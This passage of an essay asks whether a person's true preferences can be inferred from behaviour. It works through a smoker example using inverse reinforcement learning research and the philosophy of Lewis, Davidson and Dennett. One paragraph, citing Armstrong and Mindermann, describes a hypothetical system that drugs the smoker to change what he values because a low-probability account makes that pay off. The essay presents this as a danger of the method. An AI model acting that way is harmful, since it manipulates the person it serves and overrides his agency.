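The last method predicted behaviour best. When the researchers moved the walls, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect agent's moves, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a perfect planner. But it had learned almost nothing about the agent's goals, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would lead us to expect.

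The researchers called their findings mixed. An exact planning algorithm scored 98.1% on the perfect agent, against about 87% for the learned planners, so they thought the drawbacks of using a neural network outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. But the exact algorithm assumed near-perfect planning, which was correct for that agent. Over all twelve agents it averaged only 71.9%, because it scored under 9% on two of the noisy ones.

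Starting from a perfect planner assumes that people are nearly rational, while using known rewards assumes that they make the same kinds of mistakes on different tasks. Shah and colleagues call the second assumption strong because people may have separate rules of thumb for each task. Known rewards are most useful for drawing conclusions about the same task. Rawat and Rust discuss tennis players, who presumably serve to win the point, so their choices reveal what they believe about their opponents. We could likewise learn how the smoker errs at chess, but it is doubtful that he errs about cigarettes in the same way.

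### Work from 2026 on imperfect people

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use data from several people, none of whom needs to plan well. For each person, the analyst specifies a limit on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible. The algorithm keeps every reward function under which each person's behaviour stays within their limit. More data can only reduce this set, and Kim and colleagues prove that with enough variety in the data, the set can come close to the one an ideal demonstrator would reveal.

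The result depends on the limits being correct. Suppose we treat the smoker as two demonstrators with the same values, one in calm weeks and one in stressful weeks. He smokes on one evening in ten when calm and on eight in ten when stressed. If he values only abstaining, at 1 per evening, he falls short of the best he could do by an average of 0.1 per evening in calm weeks and 0.8 in stressful ones. If he values only smoking, also at 1 per evening, he falls short by 0.9 and 0.2.

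An analyst who trusts the calm weeks might set the limits at 0.1 for calm and 0.8 for stressed, and would conclude that he can't want only to smoke. An analyst with the same data who trusts the stressful weeks might set them at 0.9 for calm and 0.2 for stressed, and would conclude that he can't want only to abstain. Both pairs of limits allow for the possibility that he doesn't care either way, because he can't fall short if every evening is worth the same to him. Kim and colleagues recognise this problem and add rules to exclude such reward functions.

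Other work estimates wants and errors together. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns a probability to each combination of preferences and decision-making flaws, then raises the probability of combinations that predict the observed choices well. Uncertainty about the flaws then makes the estimate of preferences uncertain too, which is better than a confident wrong answer. But if "he values health and is easily tempted" and "he values smoking and is not tempted" predict the same choices, observing those choices doesn't change their relative probability, which the analyst set at the start.

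Stated preferences also depend on beliefs. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about what an AI agent could do significantly changed which of its behaviours they preferred. Someone who thinks a robot is clumsy may prefer that it take the long way round a vase, but prefer the direct route after learning that it is careful.

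### How many labels it takes

Armstrong remarked that two bits of information would rule out the three degenerate pairs. One yes-or-no answer could be that the smoker wants some things more than others, which rules out the indifferent account. The other could be that he is sometimes but not always mistaken, which rules out the greedy and anti-greedy accounts.

But an account that is greedy on every evening except 3 March satisfies both conditions. If the analyst adds that the smoker makes more than one mistake, an account with two mistakes still fits. Over 1,000 evenings there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to sort his choices into mistakes and non-mistakes. Without a general rule, the analyst must give 1,000 yes-or-no answers to pick out one of them, which means supplying the whole classification. The rule "every cigarette he smokes while craving is a mistake" would replace most of those answers, but that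 rule is what the smoker's friends disagree about.

Armstrong thinks an analyst who could look inside the brain, and identify one part as a pleasure centre and another as a part that retrieves information, would probably need fewer labels. For the smoker whose brain adds craving (4) and pleasure (3) and weighs them against concern for his health (6), three labels are enough to judge his choice every evening, each saying whether one signal expresses something he values. If the analyst labels craving as an error, the comparison is 3 against 6, and the cigarette is a mistake. If the analyst labels all three as values, it is 7 against 6, and the cigarette is what he wants.

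That is a large reduction, but it still leaves eight possible answers, all of which fit the causal model. It also depends on each part playing the same role every time, but the habit system that makes him light a cigarette after coffee also makes him fasten his seat belt.

### How people read one another

A reader objected to Armstrong that he knew his own preferences, so a perfect simulation of his brain must contain them. Armstrong answered that people recognise preferences, in themselves and in others, using a *theory of mind*, the largely shared habit of reading motives into behaviour. An analyst who wants to use this theory of mind has to write it out or find where it is in the brain.

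This standard handles far more cases than the others, which often rely on it. For example, *Beyond algorithmic equivalence* applied the rule that irrelevant inputs are noise to a random number, and few people would object. But the smell of coffee is an input too, and it makes the smoker want a cigarette. An economist who follows Bernheim and Rangel may call the smell a cue that triggers a mistake, while someone who thinks that coffee and cigarettes go together may find it as relevant as cheese is to wine. People settle such questions by imagining what it is like to be the smoker.

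Writing the standard out would be difficult. Armstrong compares applying it to other skills that people find easy but programmers find hard to reproduce. The standard also varies between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They add that psychologists discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that ordinary judgement had missed them.

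Armstrong imagines an alien who tries to learn the standard by observation. The alien's own species is sincere in public and when emotional, so she assumes people are too. She finds plenty of evidence for this, since people praise the powerful in public and serve them, and mock them only in private. If a human takes her aside and calmly explains the mistake, she discounts what he says because he is calm and they are alone. She may even agree politely, because she thinks private agreement doesn't commit her to anything.

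One reader replied that an AI system learning people's values would need some labelled examples of good and bad things anyway, which would presumably show it which kind of speech to trust. That would probably work, but the labels would then provide information that the system couldn't get from observation. The number it would need depends on how much biases have in common. Armstrong hopes that a few examples will let an algorithm recognise the rest, but he notes that racial bias, hindsight bias and the illusion of control seem quite different from one another and from the effect of a random number.

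### Acting without choosing one account

A friend doesn't always need to know which account is true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward function from those that fit the evidence and act as if it were correct. They propose choosing the action whose worst loss, over all the reward functions that fit, is smallest. An invented example shows how this works:

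| What the friend does | Loss if he wants to quit | Loss if he wants to smoke | Loss if he wants the opposite of what a quitter wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides his cigarettes | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Leaves him alone | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Offers him a lift to a clinic | 2 | 1 | 8 |

If only the first two accounts fit the evidence, the friend should offer the lift, because she can lose no more than 2. Lazzati and Metelli call this guaranteed limit the *uninformativeness* of the evidence for the task. She can use it to judge whether she knows enough to act, which she could not do with a single best guess. If the reversed account also fits, she could lose 8 by offering the lift, and no single action has a smaller worst-case loss. A premise that excludes that account is therefore very useful, even if she never decides between the other two.

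If the task is to write down a person's values, the safest answer is the reward function with the smallest worst-case error. Lazzati and Metelli point out that this function can fall outside the set that fits the evidence. Suppose the evidence leaves two possibilities for a smoker: smoking is worth 1 to him and abstaining 0, or the reverse. The safest reward function gives 0.5 to each, so it describes him as indifferent, which neither possibility allows.

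She could instead weight the accounts by how likely they are and choose the action with the best average. Far-fetched accounts would then have less influence than plausible ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann describe a danger. Suppose a system could drug the smoker to change what he pursues, and it assigns a 1% chance to the account on which he would then truly value whatever the drug made him pursue. An ordinary evening is worth 6 to him on every account. A drugged evening is worth 1,000 on the unlikely account and nothing on the others, so its average is 10, and the system drugs him.

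### What would justify a premise

Wide agreement is some evidence that a premise isn't just one analyst's preference. Nearly everyone thinks that a random number shouldn't affect the price of a keyboard. But nearly everyone in Huckleberry Finn's town would have agreed that he was wrong to help Jim. People also tend to disagree about cases like the smoker's, where a premise is most needed.

Requiring that the person accept the standard addresses a different worry, that the analyst is imposing it on them. This seems important for anyone who plans to act on the result. The weakness of this requirement is that people accept different standards at different times, as the smoker does in the morning and at midnight.

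An analyst can also vary the premise and see which conclusions survive. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that evidence only partly identifies a learned reward, and that maximising it can't be read as improving people's welfare without a model that links the two, so trying several models is a good response. One of Gruber and Köszegi's two models treats smokers' choices as consistent over time and the other doesn't, but both support a tax that covers the harm smokers do to others. A government can set the tax at that level without choosing between the models, but any further tax depends on which model is right.

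This is the most useful of the three tests because it shows where the choice of premise matters. But somebody has to choose the range of premises it covers. If the range includes the reversed account of every smoker, hardly any conclusion about cigarettes holds throughout it. Most people would leave that account out because they don't recognise anyone they know in it, but excluding it for that reason again relies on agreement.

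## Whether there is a fact about a person's true preferences

The smoker's friends have been looking for a premise that would let them infer what he really wants. If there is no fact about this, then a method's failure to find one is not a defect, and the friends have to decide how to treat him on other grounds. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether there is such a fact, and one of them began by assuming that the interpreter knows every physical fact.

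### Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know the charge and position of every particle in a man called Karl, his whole physical history, and what would have happened had anything been different. We know nothing else about him, and from this we have to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis is asking how the physical facts make it true that Karl wants one thing and not another, rather than how anyone could find this out in practice. He assumes that two physically identical Karls could not differ in what they want, so if the physical facts leave part of what Karl wants undetermined, nothing else determines it.

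He proposes six constraints on a correct interpretation:

- *Charity*: Karl believes and wants what he ought to, by our lights, allowing for the life he has had.
- *Rationalization*: his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does.
- *Truthfulness*: he and the people he talks to generally try to speak truly, and expect it of one another.
- *Generativity*: the meanings of his sentences follow from a finite and fairly simple set of rules.
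- *Manifestation*: what he could be brought to say normally reflects what he believes.
- *Triangle*: his beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Lewis relies mainly on the first two to find Karl's desires. In applying charity, he prefers to suppose that Karl more or less shares our basic values, and that different beliefs and a different upbringing have led him to different desires. For example, Karl may like raw eel because he learned to. A cruder version of charity would give Karl our own desires wherever possible.

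Lewis takes the constraints from common sense. He thinks words like "desire" get their meaning from what everybody takes for granted about people, so he keeps scientific discoveries out of the constraints, "on pain of changing the subject". Brain research could therefore show which of Karl's states are desires, but it could not change what makes a state a desire.

Charity and rationalization conflict when the smoker lights a cigarette. Rationalization supports an interpretation on which smoking was the best choice by his own standards. Charity, applied by friends who value health, supports one on which he values health too. Lewis accepted that sometimes no interpretation satisfies every constraint and several compromises are equally good, and he suggested the "confused desires of a compulsive thief" as a possible example. The smoker looks like another. If so, there may be no fact about whether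 he wants the cigarette more than he wants to abstain, and even complete knowledge of his physical state might not settle the question.

Lewis would not accept that two very different interpretations could both satisfy all the constraints perfectly. He wrote that proving this possible would show that we had not yet found all the constraints. He called this a credo, and the label fits because no counterexample could count against it.

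### Swapping possible worlds

Nine years later, Lewis himself described a counterexample to a shorter list of constraints. *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) considers a person whose inner states we know by their causal roles: what causes each state, how it affects the others, and what behaviour it leads to, including in circumstances that never arise. The interpreter has to decide what each state is a belief about or a desire for.

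Suppose Karl gives money to a famine charity and will never learn what happened to it. Keeping the money is worth 0 to him. Here are two accounts of why he gives:

| | The money feeds children | The money poisons children |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible account | Probability 0.9, value 10 | Probability 0.1, value −10 |
| Swapped account | Probability 0.1, value −10 | Probability 0.9, value 10 |

On both accounts, giving has an expected value of 9 − 1 = 8, so Karl gives. On the swapped account he expects the money to poison children and hopes that it will. Lewis shows that, in his simplified model, we can always exchange the probabilities and values of two possible worlds that are alike in everything the person does and observes, and the new account will predict the same behaviour after any evidence. It will also fit the causal roles of the person's states equally well, so a complete causal model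 of Karl's brain would not exclude it. Lewis conjectured that the same exchange would be possible in a more realistic model.

The swapped account is harder to rule out than the reversed account of the smoker. If people mostly pursue what they want, the reversed account is false, but the swapped account could still be true, because in it Karl pursues what he wants without error.

Lewis had two remedies. One was charity again, since someone who had lived Karl's life would be unlikely to want children poisoned. The other was *naturalness*. Some properties mark a real similarity between things, and others are arbitrary groupings. Green things have much more in common than "grue" things, which are green if somebody examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. Lewis proposed that natural properties are more eligible to be what a person's thoughts are about. Suppose a woman born on a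 Tuesday tries to stay alive. She might want a long life, or she might want a long life unless she was born on a Monday, in which case she wants to live for an even number of weeks. She would act the same either way, but the first desire is far more natural, so on Lewis's view that is the one she has.

This also bears on the problem that a contrived programming language can make any account short. Lewis noticed the same problem in physics, where anyone can state a whole theory in one line by inventing a word for it. He proposed comparing theories only in a vocabulary that refers to natural properties. If he was right, there is a privileged language for measuring simplicity, at least roughly.

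In Lewis's theory, the extra constraint concerns the thing a thought is about, not the thinker. An analyst who looked for it in Karl's brain would be looking, as Lewis put it, "on the wrong side of the relationship". Part of what makes it true that the woman wants a long life is a fact about long lives.

Naturalness rules out bizarre accounts, but it does little to settle what the smoker truly prefers, because health, pleasure and relief from craving are all ordinary things to want. It doesn't help with Karl's donation either. Feeding children and poisoning them are about equally natural, so only the principle of charity can rule out the swapped account.

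### Facts about what is reasonable

The philosopher Robert Williams develops this approach further in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2021), starting with perception. The metal strip in a thermostat represents the room's temperature because its function is to bend by different amounts at different temperatures, and he gives a similar account of the human senses. He argues that beliefs and desires need something more, and proposes that the correct interpretation of a person's inner states is the one that makes the person most rational. He takes facts about which beliefs and actions are justified as a basic ingredient of the theory.

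*The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, Pautz's review of the book in which Williams sets out this theory, illustrates it with a woman called Sally. An enemy throws a rock at her and she steps aside. We would say that she saw the rock coming and didn't want it to hit her. Another consistent interpretation is that she believed the rock was moving away, wanted it to hit her, and thought that stepping aside would magically bring it back. The step would then still make sense as a means to her end. Williams calls this *structural* rationality, and argues that the correct interpretation must also make her *substantively* rational, meaning that she responds to the reasons she actually has. Sally has a reason to avoid pain and none to believe in the magic, which favors the first interpretation.

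Armstrong and Mindermann treat a premise like this as something the analyst adds. Williams treats it as a fact that helps make it true that Sally wanted to avoid the rock. If he is right, the smoker's friends can be mistaken about which premise to use, and the one who is correct has discovered something. But they would discover it by thinking about what people have reason to want, and a brain scan could only supply the facts of the case they apply the premise to.

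How much that would help with the smoker depends on how precise the reasons are. Pautz points out that Williams says less about reasons for wanting things than about reasons for believing them, and suggests that feelings might supply some. Pain may give a person a reason to avoid it, which would be enough for the example of the rock. A cigarette gives the smoker a reason to smoke, because he enjoys it, and a reason not to, because it makes him cough. An interpretation on which he cares more about the enjoyment would make him responsive to a reason, and so would one on which he cares more about the cough. To choose between them, the theory would need to specify how much each reason weighs.

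In *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that rules of interpretation can produce a single answer. They observe that three people with different desires and beliefs would each interpret the same woman charitably but differently. Decision theory includes theorems showing that if her preferences obey certain rules, we can calculate how strongly she believes and wants things from those preferences alone. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that an interpreter who relies on the existing theorems must fail in one of three ways. The method may allow several interpretations, it may not apply to ordinary people, or it may need information beyond the physical facts.

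People who make Allais's choices break the rules of standard decision theory, which is why Lewis's theory might not apply to ordinary people. Elliott replies in *Radical Misinterpretation* that the theory never required ideal rationality, only what Lewis called a "modicum of rationality", with room for error. This defence is fair, but it makes the smoker's case less determinate, because a standard loose enough to fit real people will usually allow more than one account of what a person prefers.

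### Patterns and noise

*Interpretivism* is the view that to have certain beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them. Lewis was arguing with its best-known defender, the philosopher Donald Davidson. Davidson's interpreter assumes that other people are mostly consistent, mostly right about the world and mostly in favour of what is good, all by the interpreter's own standards. According to Rawling, Davidson accepted that many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, would satisfy these assumptions and fit everything a person does.

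Davidson didn't think this was a problem. He compared it to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius, where the numbers differ but nobody thinks one scale is false. Jackman's *Radical Interpretation and the Permutation Principle* quotes his remark that if an interpreter cannot decide from the evidence what someone's words refer to, then what they refer to is not an empirical feature of the words.

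The comparison with temperature works for some rival accounts of a person. If one account gives the smoker's health a score of 4 and another gives it 40, with everything else also multiplied by ten, they differ only in units. But two accounts can also differ on whether he would rather have the cigarette, whereas Fahrenheit and Celsius always rank the same day as hotter. That difference is more than a choice of units, and it matters to a friend deciding whether to hide the packet.

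Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more detailed theory of what makes an interpretation true. He starts with images of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. In each row, a program prints ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which makes a line of black squares across the image. It then changes some dots at random. To send somebody an exact copy, we could list every dot, which takes 900 bits. Or we could send "ten black, ten white, repeated, with these exceptions", which is shorter if there are few exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the full list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

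He argues that beliefs and desires are real in this way. They let us predict that people will duck when somebody throws a brick at them, which we couldn't do by tracing light through their eyes and nerves.

But the same data can contain several real patterns. Dennett describes two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and expects many errors. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones calls noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and expects fewer errors. Both make money. Brown might call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, and Jones might reply that his bets are easier to calculate and just as profitable. Dennett says there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong.

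Suppose the smoker's friends, Jones and Brown, have a record of 1,000 evenings, including which ones he spent craving a cigarette.

| | Pattern | Exceptions | Bits needed to list the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | He abstains | 30% | About 880 |
| Brown | He abstains when calm and smokes when craving | 5% | About 290 |

Both patterns are real, because each describes the evenings in fewer than the 1,000 bits needed to list them. If each man treats his pattern as what the smoker wants, Jones counts 300 evenings as mistakes and Brown counts only 50, so Brown counts most of Jones's errors as things the smoker wants. Brown's better predictions don't make his the better account of the smoker's values. An even more complicated pattern with no exceptions would predict better still, but it would be the greedy account, on which the smoker wants whatever the smoker does.

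Dennett also notes that people want different things from a pattern. Sometimes they want an exact copy, noise included. A copy-editor wants to remove the noise, and she can correct misspelled words because she knows how English words are spelled. The smoker's friends also want to remove the noise, but they have no equivalent of a dictionary for identifying errors.

In his wider account of the mind, Dennett thought it very unlikely that two interpretations of a person would ever do equally well, but he held that if they did, no deeper fact would decide between them. On this view, a complete model of the smoker's brain would let us predict him perfectly and discover patterns nobody had noticed, but it would not contain a further fact that made Jones or Brown right.

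### Realism about desire

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a realist, held that desires are real only if the pattern we see in people's behaviour also exists, more cleanly, as a pattern of structures in their heads. Dennett explains this view with the dot images. Anyone who looked at the program that printed them would find the perfect row of squares, with the random changes added afterwards. On Fodor's view, people likewise have a clean internal process that contains their beliefs and desires, and lapses of attention and other disturbances partly hide its results.

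If brains work like this, reading one could separate values from errors the way reading the program separates squares from specks. Dennett thought they probably don't. The order in people's behaviour could come from a great many small processes that evolution and learning have shaped to roughly approximate a rational agent. The brain might then contain no separate record of a person's values, just as a bird's wing conforms to aerodynamic principles that aren't written anywhere in the bird.

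A causal model could show which of them is right about the brain, but even a clean process would not settle which parts of it are errors. Suppose the smoker's brain works out that abstaining is best, and a separate circuit then adds a bonus for cigarettes whenever he smells coffee. The bonus arrives late, like the specks, but it is regular and could represent something he likes.

Looking inside matters most when something behaves like a person but isn't one. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine, now called Blockhead, that reproduces a particular person's behaviour by looking up each response in an enormous table. Most people think it has no desires. Christiano's lookup table of human behaviour would be a Blockhead if it controlled a body. To exclude Blockhead, Williams assigns beliefs and desires to recurring states inside a person instead of to the person directly.

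Pautz argues that this may exclude too much. He imagines a version of Sally who has experiences and acts on them but whose brain is a network without a separate state for each belief. She still seems to have beliefs and desires. Human brains may turn out to be more like hers, and it would be odd if discovering this showed that nobody had ever wanted anything. In another case, Sally sees a pebble and reaches for it, and the brain state that usually goes with her belief that a lion is near occurs once, by accident. Williams's theory seems to imply that for a moment she secretly believes there is a lion.

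Lewis was a realist too, though many philosophers classify him with Davidson. Elliott quotes his description of himself as "a robust realist about beliefs and desires". For Lewis, a desire is an inner state that typically has certain causes and effects. When we say what the desire is *for*, we are labelling this role, much as we label how hot a cup of tea is with a number of degrees that isn't found in its molecules.

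The word "typically" refers to others of the same kind. Lewis (1983) gives the example of a pocket calculator in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*. In every normal calculator of a certain model, one hardware state means that a particular number is in a memory register. In a defective one, the same state has different effects, but we would still say that the number is in the register. Similarly, a completely paralysed man can be in pain although his pain does nothing, because he is in the state that causes wincing and complaints in other people. A brain scan interpreted with knowledge of other people could reveal his pain, although his behaviour never would.

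An analyst would therefore need to study many brains to interpret the smoker's. Comparing him with other people might show that some part of his brain is working abnormally, but Lewis's theory uses the comparison to decide what a state is a desire for, not whether the desire is a mistake. The Parkinson's patient who starts gambling while taking a dopamine agonist is presumably in a state that is a strong desire to gamble in anyone, so on this theory he strongly desires to gamble. Lewis also admits that it can be unclear which group to compare a person with, and the answer might change if the patient is compared with others on the same drug.

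A further difficulty comes from the separation of wanting and liking. Common sense expects a desire to do several jobs at once. It should make people pursue a thing, make them glad to get it, and lead them to say that they want it. In a smoker whose dopamine system has become sensitised to nicotine, one state drives him towards cigarettes without making them more enjoyable. Another leads him to say that he wants to quit, and makes him glad on mornings after he has abstained. Lewis's rule for such cases, as Elliott describes it, is that a word refers to whatever comes closest to doing the whole job, provided it comes close enough. Which state comes closest depends on how much each part of the job counts. The realist has found two real states and still has to decide which of them deserves the name. (The theory that a desire is a state of the reward system makes this decision in advance.)

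### The person inside

Economists who treat some choices as mistakes often write as though people had a definite set of preferences underlying their choices. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this practice in a 2016 paper on what they call "preference purification". They say these economists picture a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts how they are expressed in choices. Correcting for the distortions should then reveal what the inner agent wants.

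They argue that psychology gives no reason to believe in this agent. In their example, cafeteria customers tend to choose cake if it is displayed prominently and fruit if the fruit is. An economist may say that the display causes a mistake. To test this, they imagine a customer with flawless reasoning, a perfect memory and complete self-control. It seems that the display could still affect what he wants. If he feels like cake when he sees cake first, he has made no error of logic, and reasoning alone cannot tell him which to want.

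Experiments on gambles suggest that people sometimes have no preference until asked for one. Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1990 that 71% of people preferred an 8/9 chance of winning $4 to a 1/9 chance of winning $40. But when asked to price each gamble, 67% put a higher price on the chance of $40, so many people must have chosen one gamble and priced the other higher. Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein discovered this pattern in 1971, and later found it among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The usual explanation is that people start from the dollar prize when they set a price, but focus more on the odds when they choose.

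A realist could say that people do have a preference between the gambles and that one of the questions distorts it, but the answers don't show which one. A causal model of the brain would show how it answers each question and predict both answers. If the brain ranks the gambles only when asked, there is no earlier ranking for the model to reveal.

This evidence is strongest for unfamiliar choices between options of similar value. Nobody needs to construct a preference for $40 over $4, and the smoker presumably had a settled preference for health over lung cancer before anyone asked. But giving up tonight's cigarette for a slightly lower risk in thirty years is much more like a choice between gambles, and he may never have had a settled preference about that.

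### Better explanation for whom

Researchers who want machines to learn people's values have had the same dispute. In an exchange with Kokotajlo about simplicity, Armstrong wrote that dividing an agent into a planner and a reward function amounts to taking what Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, treating something as an agent with beliefs and desires. He wrote that we choose to do this either to predict the agent more easily, which was Dennett's purpose, or to find out its preferences and satisfy them, which is Armstrong's. He concluded that the division is not a natural fact about the world. Kokotajlo was inclined to agree but wasn't sure, and thought the question made no difference to his own argument.

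The difference in purpose seems important. Someone who uses the intentional stance to predict people can discover a bad interpretation by losing bets. A friend who hides the smoker's cigarettes to satisfy his real preferences has no comparable test, because if he complains, she can say that the complaint is one of his errors.

Charlie Steiner, the commenter with the thermostat, made a similar point to June Ku, arguing that people's desires also depend on what their brains are connected to. If a superintelligent machine's first human subject had an electrode in the pleasure centre, the machine might conclude that people value pleasant brain states. If it first studied people living as their distant ancestors did, it might conclude that they value nutritious food and healthy babies, although the brains would be basically the same. Steiner suggested thinking of preferences as parts of our model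 of a person instead of as things inside the person. This was why he asked for whom attributing desires gives a better explanation, if not for Laplace's demon.

Ku replies as a functionalist, combining Chalmers's account of implementation with Dennett's intentional stance to say what role a physical state must play to be a real desire. Ku accounts for the person's surroundings by separating what a thought means from what it picks out. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may apply to the same animals, but they mean different things. For Ku, the brain determines what a desire means, and that meaning and the world together determine what would satisfy it.

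Dennett answers at least part of Steiner's question better than Ku did. In one of his examples, the cells of a grid switch on and off according to a single simple rule. With enough cells, somebody could build a chess-playing computer in the grid. A being with unlimited patience could predict the computer's next move by applying the rule to trillions of cells, without ever thinking about chess. But a shorter description, that the computer is trying to win and this is its best move, would still be available and mostly accurate, and it would be shorter no matter who is looking. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter test in the same spirit, in which a system really has a pattern to the extent that a short program can read the pattern off it. This would exclude the very complicated maps that made untrained networks appear to follow an algorithm.

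Steiner's question arises again when several short descriptions are available. The program that reads the smoker's values off his brain is almost the same length as the program that reads off their negatives. Jones and Brown both have short descriptions, and which is better depends on what somebody wants to use it for. Steiner would tell Laplace's demon to "model me according to my own standards for intentionality". This answer is attractive because it gives the choice to the person being interpreted. But people rarely have standards detailed enough to decide how much of a craving counts as wanting, and the smoker's standards differ between morning and midnight.

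Lewis considered two ways to speak about a person whose best interpretations conflict. One is to credit him only with what all the interpretations assign. The smoker then wants to be healthy rather than ill, and enjoys cigarettes, but there is no answer to whether he wants this cigarette on balance. The other, which Lewis called more daring, is to credit him with everything that any of them assigns. The smoker then wants on balance to smoke it and also wants on balance not to. Neither way settles whether his friends should hide the packet. They can still ask what he has agreed to, what he would thank them for, and whether the decision is theirs to make.
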